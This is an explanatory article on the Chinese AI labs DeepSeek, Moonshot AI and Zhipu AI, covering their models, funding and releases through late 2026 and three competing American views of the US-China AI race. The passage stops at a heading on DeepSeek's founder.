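# DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI: Chinese labs pursuing AGI, and how US-China competition shapes claims about them

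## The three labs and their models

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI are Chinese companies that develop large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots and programming assistants. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and the other two in Beijing. Zhipu now goes by the name Z.ai. All three say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, though they word the goal differently. Since early 2025 their models have come close enough to the best American ones to move share prices and draw the attention of officials in Washington and Beijing. How close they are is disputed, and many of those who supply the figures have a stake in the answer.

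### Basic terms

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it continues a piece of text. In the first stage of training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights whenever it predicts the text incorrectly. A later stage, post-training, rewards the model for completing tasks such as repairing a program. Training compute is the amount of calculation both stages take, which depends on how many chips a company has, how good they are and how long they run. A new version may be an existing model with further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, for example, describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier K3 with much more compute spent on post-training.

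A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Most comparisons of models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model real fault reports from 12 public software projects and checks its repairs by running tests on the changed code. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used 489 such problems in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), alongside tests in science, mathematics and hacking. A score measures performance only on the tasks in the set, and a model trained on the questions can score higher than its ability warrants.

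An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI and Anthropic instead offer their leading models only through servers that they or their partners control. Open weights seldom come with the training data, and the terms of use vary. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot released K3 under its own licence instead of a standard open-source one. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips, so in practice users need a data centre or a cloud account to run it.

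### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that trades using computer models. The company turned away outside investors for more than two years, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体).

DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in its first funding round in June 2026, which valued the company at about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion), according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Liang put in around 20 billion yuan of his own. 钛媒体 reported that the other investors, except a national AI fund, had to place their money in an entity that Liang holds, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years. According to company records, he personally owns 34% of the company and has 100% of the votes.

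In a second round in October, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, or roughly $92 billion at the same exchange rate. It was the largest venture investment in a Chinese AI company to that date. The internet company Tencent contributed 10 billion yuan to each round, while the battery maker CATL and its chairman contributed 5 billion to the first and 10 billion to the second, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), on the finance portal Eastmoney. State-owned investors supplied 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first. This gives state bodies a large financial interest in DeepSeek's success, but the investment alone does not show that the state directs the company, because Liang kept all the votes in the first round. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) listed model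 training, computing infrastructure and recruitment as uses for the money, and mentioned a large data centre that DeepSeek is reportedly building in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.

DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and its income comes mainly from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models for a per-token fee. In the first seven months of 2026 it took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.5 billion. In those seven months DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan and spent about 11 billion yuan on renting servers and buying chips, up from 1.2 billion in all of 2025, according to 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* on the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

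In September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported a much higher figure, annualised revenue of $1 billion. The two figures are compatible because an annualised figure assumes that recent sales will continue for a year. One billion dollars a year is about $83 million a month, more than DeepSeek had earned in total from January to July. DeepSeek's revenue rose partly because in August it raised the price of output from V4-Pro, its largest model, from $0.87 per million tokens to $1.98, or $3.96 at busy hours. That was still far below the $15 that Moonshot charged for K3 and the $25 that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.

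### The release of R1

DeepSeek became famous outside the industry in the last week of January 2025. It had released a general model, V3, on 26 December 2024, and followed it on 20 January with R1, a reasoning model trained to write out long working before answering. OpenAI had introduced this approach four months earlier with o1 but had not published the details. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on the method, and offered the model free in an app that quickly topped Apple's American download chart.

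On 27 January Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most frontier models, lost 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company. Investors had assumed that better models would need ever more chips. They began to doubt this because DeepSeek had reported a very low cost for training V3, although the figure covered only part of its spending. Investors were judging future demand for chips, within days and on little evidence, so the sell-off was not a measure of R1's capability.

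Politicians reacted as quickly. President Trump, one week into his second term, called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, partly to slow work of this kind, so supporters and opponents of the restrictions both began to cite R1. Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government devices. In China, Liang had joined a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, and four weeks later he was among the business leaders Xi Jinping received in Beijing. Washington had put Zhipu on the Entity List, its export blacklist, in the week before R1 came out.

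### Moonshot AI

Yang Zhilin, a language-model researcher with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its chatbot, Kimi, first drew Chinese users by handling very long documents. Moonshot's best-known backer, the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of it, according to Alibaba's annual report for the year to March 2024. Tencent has invested too. In June 2026 Moonshot was seeking another $2 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, ahead of a possible listing in Hong Kong, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters in *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026).

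Moonshot is a private company and does not have to publish accounts, so outsiders know less about its income than about that of the other two labs. It sells Kimi subscriptions, a programming tool called Kimi Code, an office assistant called Kimi Work, and API access. Its prices have fallen, while DeepSeek's have risen. In July 2026, K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The stronger K3.1 Pro, released in October, cost $2 and $10. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that this was half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

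### Zhipu AI (Z.ai)

Zhipu is the oldest of the three and the only one that is publicly traded. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019, building on the work of the Knowledge Engineering Group in the university's computer science department. It released its first GLM model in March 2021. On 8 January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong, and it has since announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) presents it as the world's first listed company centred on AGI.

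CAISI reported that Zhipu's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. For years, most of its revenue came from installing models on the computers of Chinese companies and public bodies. It now also sells API access and a subscription for programmers, the GLM Coding Plan. In November 2026, its online platform passed 10 million developers worldwide.

Investors have valued Zhipu on its prospects. The company was worth $7 billion when it listed. By 17 June its market value had reached $95 billion, and a month later it was $65 billion, still more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. According to 钛媒体, shares in Zhipu and its rival MiniMax then fell sharply after the summer, when early investors became free to sell. Any valuation of these companies therefore needs a date.

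DeepSeek may soon join Zhipu on the stock market. Gonzalez (2026) wrote in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* that analysts expected a listing soon after the October funding round, and 张 reported that the company had hired banks to prepare a Shanghai listing for 2027.

The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also develop AI models, Qwen and Doubao respectively, and fund them with profits from much larger businesses. MiniMax, which also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, is more like the three labs, but its market value was only $17.7 billion in June.

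### Why the companies give their weights away

A company that publishes its main model's weights gives up some control over who sells it, since any cloud provider with enough chips can offer the same model, perhaps for less. The Chinese labs accept this for several commercial reasons. Open weights attract developers who would hesitate to depend on an unfamiliar Chinese supplier, and they let foreign customers keep their data on their own machines. They also let other companies sell the models for the labs. Amazon's cloud service began offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and shares revenue according to use. The business news service Yicai observed that this spares Zhipu from building a full sales network abroad, in an item listed beside 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). A lab that trails the best closed models also has less to lose by publishing its weights, because it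 could not charge the prices those models command.

The companies limit the revenue they lose by giving models away by selling them first and releasing the weights later. Moonshot put K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October, with the weights due by 4 November. For about a week and a half after each launch, customers who wanted the newest model had to buy it from Moonshot. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows that the downloadable version again carries a custom licence.

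### Main releases to December 2026

The table lists the labs' main models beside the strongest American ones from the same months. Claude models come from Anthropic, GPT and o-series models from OpenAI, and Gemini models from Google. Dates for DeepSeek's models come from the running release list on its developer site (DeepSeek, 2025). Models in the same row do not necessarily perform equally well.

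| Date | Chinese model | Strongest American models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | o1 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview (limited access) |
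| 24 April 2026 (preview); 13 August (general release of V4-Pro) | DeepSeek V4 | In April: as for Kimi K2.6 |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview (limited access) |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| By September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon |
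| 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 |

Both sides are releasing models faster. DeepSeek released V3.2 a little over ten months after R1, while five of the Chinese models in the table came out in the five months from late June to late November 2026. Some of these are smaller steps than their names suggest. V4.1-Flash, for instance, is part of DeepSeek's cheaper and faster line and has 552 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro. Even so, China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reported that, according to DeepSeek, it beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests.

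All three labs were active in the weeks before December. Moonshot had put the K3.1 Pro weights on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, and on 13 November it gave outside developers access to its app's functions, including web search and speech.

Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in stages. Coding Plan subscribers received it on 23 November, with the ability to interpret images and a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) reports that the API opened on 2 December at the previous model's price, after a safety assessment that Zhipu had set as a condition. GLM-5.4 is Zhipu's first flagship with a "loop"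 design, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly to get more computation out of each parameter. Zhipu says this brings it level with models of two to three trillion parameters. The company plans to publish the weights but has given no date, and says its next model will be significantly larger.

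## Three views of the Chinese labs

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day prominent Americans had drawn different lessons from it. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, warned that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, asked what American companies were getting for $1 trillion of AI spending when China was spending so much less, and called for a congressional investigation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*.

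Most people who debate the Chinese labs fall into three camps. Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia want the United States to build faster, regulate less and sell its technology abroad, and Sacks points to how close the Chinese have come. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and many members of Congress want tighter controls to preserve the American lead, because they think the Chinese labs still depend on American technology. Some scholars and journalists deny that the two countries are racing towards AGI, and think the story of a race mainly benefits the people who tell it. Chinese commentators agree with them on some points.

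### The case for building faster and selling abroad

Sacks no longer holds the title of White House "AI czar", but he co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He called K3 "concerning" because it was the first Chinese model to lead Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models by blind comparisons of the web pages they build. He added that it was "scoring at or near the frontier" on other tests, as Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

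Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, went further, writing that the gap had shrunk from six to eight months to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* treated the change as a threat to the valuations of American labs and to the case for ever-larger data centres. However, K3 did not lead every ranking. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis placed it behind the two newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

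Sacks's next premise is that rules slow down only the country that adopts them. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, while the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". He wants the government to deal with particular risks "in a targeted way" and otherwise leave companies alone, as he thinks it did with the internet. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has said that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Cruz and Vance in *The AI Race Isn't Real* to argue against them.

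Sacks has said that America wins the AI race if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The stack is the set of products that AI needs, from chips and data storage to the models themselves. This goal does not depend on anyone building AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that has effectively proved wrong.

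If winning means adoption, a cheap Chinese model can hurt the US position without being the best. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist interviewed in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), said that for 98% of customers a difference of 1 or 2% is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that US trade policy will have to do more than warn other countries about the risks of Chinese models, because many of them see no affordable American alternative. It predicts that China will supply the technology other countries build on unless the United States spreads its own.

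Nvidia applies similar reasoning to chips. It has called export controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks has argued more fully that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. The strongest version of this argument is about software. Programmers write for the chips they can buy, and code written with Nvidia's tools is hard to move to another company's hardware. A ban therefore pushes Chinese programmers towards Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and guarantees it customers at home while it improves its products for export. Phenomenal World (2025), a magazine, judged that the Biden administration's controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

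The American chipmaker AMD does not go as far as its competitor Nvidia. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export control, but saw an opportunity to get an American stack "out into the world", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). By then the Trump administration had advanced plans to let both companies sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

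After K3, the dispute spread to open-weight models because Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese ones. In late July, industry leaders including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signed a letter defending open systems. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 smaller companies, said a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models from China and elsewhere. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), a news report republished by ChinaTechNews, reports both the letter and Godfrey's comment.

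K3 adds less to Sacks's case than his response suggests, because he was already giving the same advice. In January 2025 he said R1 had shown that Trump was right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that on 8 June 2026 he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation. Light regulation might be the right policy whatever the size of the gap. But K3 is not evidence that approval rules slowed the American labs, because those rules were still a proposal in July 2026.

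Sacks and Nvidia also have money at stake. Transformer lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI among Sacks's investments, and Nvidia would earn more if it could sell freely in China. Their arguments could still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who do not share them.

### The case for tighter controls

Amodei set out the opposing case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published about a week after R1 came out in January 2025. He argued that R1 made chip controls "even more existentially important", although many people had taken it as proof that the controls had failed.

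Amodei began with scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better as developers put more compute into training them. For example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. New techniques keep lowering the cost of reaching each level, perhaps by a factor of four a year, he guessed. Companies spend the savings on a more capable model instead of buying fewer chips, because the extra capability is worth more to them than the money.

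This let Amodei explain DeepSeek's low costs without supposing a breakthrough. If costs fall about fourfold each year, a company should be able to match a year-old American model for a third or a quarter of the original cost. He also judged V3 to be weaker than the American models, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in compute, so training it for about an eighth of their cost would have been normal progress. He put V3 close to American models seven to ten months older and praised its engineering. R1 impressed him less. He wrote that training models to reason was so new that a little spending still produced large gains, and that for a short time several companies could do it well.

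Amodei's policy argument depends on his forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have enough chips. He thought whether China did would depend on the controls, since he did not expect Chinese-made chips to compete with American ones any time soon.

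He argued that smuggling could not fill the gap. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Some were legal to sell to China, some had probably been shipped before a ban, and some had very likely been smuggled. He thought a country could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

Amodei then described two possible worlds. If China gets the chips, both countries will have extremely capable AI, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, pull ahead. If China does not get them, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, that lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He described DeepSeek's staff as "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology",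 not as adversaries, and objected instead to the government they answer to. He wanted to keep that government from military dominance but said China should still share in the medical and economic benefits of AI.

Amodei's argument does not require Chinese models to be far behind, and he wrote it in response to one that was close. A strong Chinese model such as K3 therefore does not refute it by itself. Evidence that a Chinese lab could build the most powerful systems with far fewer chips than its American rivals would challenge it more seriously.

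Some supporters of controls also want a lead because it would leave time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the leading country could use part of its lead to spend extra time on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. For instance, a lab six months ahead of its rivals could spend three months on testing and still release first. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

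Amodei continued in the same direction in his later writing. In January 2026 he called for transparency laws and chip controls, with regulation meant to gain time without halting progress, according to Quartz. Harvey (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO* that Amodei, speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos the same month, likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In an essay that June, Amodei grouped export controls with policies that keep options open until governments are ready to do more, and said such policies were not enough.

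In September 2026 he proposed further measures that he believed would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He also wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China. Both statements appear in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which attacks the essay.

On 27 July 2026, the day the K3 weights were due, Amodei denied that he also wants to ban open-weight models, though opponents often assume he does. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But he thinks they carry risks because their makers cannot easily monitor how people use them, and he wants compulsory safety tests for both open and closed models. The headline of *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) adds that he opposes selling chips to China.

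Supporters of controls see distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, as a second kind of dependence. Amodei took no position on it in his 2025 essay, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts. If Chinese labs get much of their ability this way, blocking the accounts would widen the gap, and a high score for a Chinese model would partly reflect American research. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, complains of this copying, and the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch calls compute the "single most important input to winning".

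Congress has taken up both concerns. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a package of export control bills by wide margins. The package included the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the MATCH Act, which covers the machines and parts needed to make advanced chips. The same day, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing called "Stealth Stealing". On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum against distillation by foreign companies. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) lists these steps as evidence that American industry and government are acting together.

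Rendall and colleagues point out a gap in the safety argument. A lead makes caution possible, but a government that cares little about alignment may use its entire lead to go faster. They think the Trump administration is such a government. Aschenbrenner also assumed that China would not start a war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). An American monopoly on such a system could help a would-be dictator at home.

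In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, and by how much, to gain military dominance, and why the quality of its models should matter more than its factories, energy supply and alliances. Amodei's 2025 essay answers this only in part, by supposing that AI will speed up progress in every other field.

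Some critics also accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for cooperation from the country he wants to restrain. Sacks has complained of "companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning firms that want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competition, but the approval process it has proposed would also let the government block Anthropic's own releases.

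### The case against the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, denies that the race Sacks and Amodei describe exists. He writes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage that gives the reasoning: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." On this account, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

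Much of the case rests on what China does with AI. According to Transformer, the country's main AI plan is about using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. The government has made no concerted move to centralise control of the country's compute, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state programme to build AGI. A Chinese expert quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* said that there was some interest in AGI but that it was not driving Party policy.

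Researchers who study how technology spreads through an economy give a practical reason for this. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks that spreading AI widely suits China, which has strong industry, plenty of specialised data and many mid-level engineers, but fewer advanced chips and less money to bet on ever-larger models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers are racing on "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". Graham Webster of Stanford University hears little in China of the "epic, messianic narrative" that Americans attach to AGI.

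Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, add that neither side has imposed the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They do not see China acting, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. American behaviour does not fit such a race either, since a government set on winning it would hardly let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China, even with conditions.

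Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, attack the idea of a race more directly. They argue that the space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI has no such endpoint, so a country that gets ahead wins nothing permanent. Moving faster may even help its rivals, because knowledge leaks. Their main example is o1. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but rivals could tell from the release alone that the approach worked, and R1 soon followed.

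The professors acknowledge that some leads last. A few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest chip circuits, because both depend on huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. This supports Amodei's case, since his policy targets hardware. But the professors doubt that AI will improve itself so quickly that the first country to reach that point stays ahead. They argue that most technologies bring diminishing returns, and that chips, factories and electricity would still limit the leader.

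The critics also ask who benefits from talk of a race. An article in Transformer, which draws on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, traces the story of a race to China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on fields such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a data company, warned Congress about Chinese spending on AI, and the company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

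Companies have also used competition with China as an argument against particular laws. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy, and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

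*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate AI hearings from 2023 and 2024, likewise found that industry witnesses often invoked competition and hostility between countries. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage.

The last argument in this case is that talk of a race could start one. If American leaders announce a race, Chinese leaders may feel forced to join it, and each side will see the other's spending as a threat. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in the Cairo Review, the China analyst Paul Triolo warns that winner-takes-all thinking raises the risk of conflict, including over Taiwan. Talk of a race may also weaken people in China who argue for caution. When the White House published an AI plan in July 2025 that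 began by declaring a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made it much harder to argue for safety measures at home.

Chinese replies support only part of this. Fudan University's article argues that talk of distillation lets American companies protect their investments and present Chinese progress as copying. It points out that the American coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. The article denies that China depends on America, but it also praises Chinese models as equal to the best from Silicon Valley and describes a worldwide contest for users.

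In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek employee who writes the low-level code that runs models on chips, published a blog post predicting that AI would match him at his job within a year. He kept working on AI because other companies would get there anyway: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He also wrote that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, as Zhang (2026) reported in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. The post shows that at least one person at a leading Chinese lab feels caught in a race, partly against an American company. It does not contradict what Sheehan says about the Chinese government, because Liu was describing competition between companies.

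The critics have good evidence about motives, because they can show who said what and what the speaker stood to gain. But a company can profit from a correct warning, so its motives do not establish whether the claim is true. The critics' evidence about Chinese intentions is weaker than their evidence about American lobbying, because it comes mostly from public documents and interviews, which would not reveal a secret programme.

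Some of it is also out of date. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two funding rounds in 2026, some of it from the state. That is still small compared with American spending, but harder to dismiss than Zhipu's $2 billion.

These sources are also less independent than their number suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* shares two of its three authors with an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which denied that a race to AGI was under way. Transformer discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China.

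### Where the positions overlap

Sacks and Amodei disagree about chips and safety rules, but they share assumptions that Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects. Both think the United States and China are in a contest that the United States can lose, and that losing would be very bad. Both also treat a strong Chinese model as a reason to do what they already recommended, as Sacks did with K3 and Amodei with R1. Many politicians in both parties share these assumptions. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere".

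Sacks and the critics of the race story agree on other things. Neither Krishnan nor Sheehan expects policy to depend on AGI arriving suddenly, and both think the spread of AI through the economy matters most. Krishnan's side concludes that America should get its products into the world first, while Sheehan concludes that policymakers who fixate on AGI have misread China.

Many people and institutions combine arguments from more than one camp. The Trump administration follows Sacks in allowing chip exports to China, but in July 2026 its Treasury secretary threatened to sanction Chinese labs over distillation, which is closer to Amodei's position. OpenAI uses competition with China to argue for lighter regulation, but has also warned about Chinese distillation and joined the campaign against curbs on open models. Arbel and Tokson reject the race but still want America to lead, and suggest that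 policymakers seek a lasting advantage in chip design, lithography and power supply. Amodei wants both a larger American lead and an eventual agreement with China.

People with the same view of the capability gap may therefore support different policies. Someone who believes the Chinese labs are weeks behind could argue for fewer rules, tighter chip controls or talks with Beijing.

### Five questions in dispute

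Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking to keep an authoritarian government from leading in AI, but much of it is about five questions of fact.

1. **What do the labs and the Chinese government want?** Amodei's argument assumes that China would turn the most powerful AI to military ends if it could build it. The critics say that the government mainly wants useful products and economic growth. The labs may also have aims that differ from the government's, since all three say they are working towards AGI.

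2. **How far behind are the Chinese models?** Fedasiuk said weeks in July 2026, a month after Sacks had said six to nine months. The answer depends on which models and tasks the estimate compares, and on whether it includes American models that their makers have not released.

3. **How much did the labs learn from American models?** Anthropic and the White House describe copying on an industrial scale. The Fudan article credits Chinese engineering, and Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3 owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. The more the labs depend on American outputs, the more the United States could slow them by cutting off access.

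4. **Do chip controls slow the Chinese labs?** Amodei expected the controls to matter more as training came to need millions of chips. Nvidia and Sacks think that they push China to develop its own, and both effects could be real at once. The controls might hold back Chinese models for several years while also helping Huawei to become a stronger competitor.

5. **What does the rivalry do to safety?** Aschenbrenner thought that a large lead would give the United States time to be careful. Rendall and colleagues think that trying to win makes both countries careless, and Sacks thinks that heavy safety rules would hand the advantage to China. The evidence to look for is whether companies and governments have in fact delayed releases, weakened tests or dropped rules because of Chinese competition.

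## What the labs and the Chinese government say they are aiming at

The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all talk openly about AGI, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has done so since the month the company got its name. They differ on what AGI means and how to reach it, and they are vague about when it will arrive. The Chinese government's AI plans concentrate instead on using AI throughout the economy.

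### Liang Wenfeng

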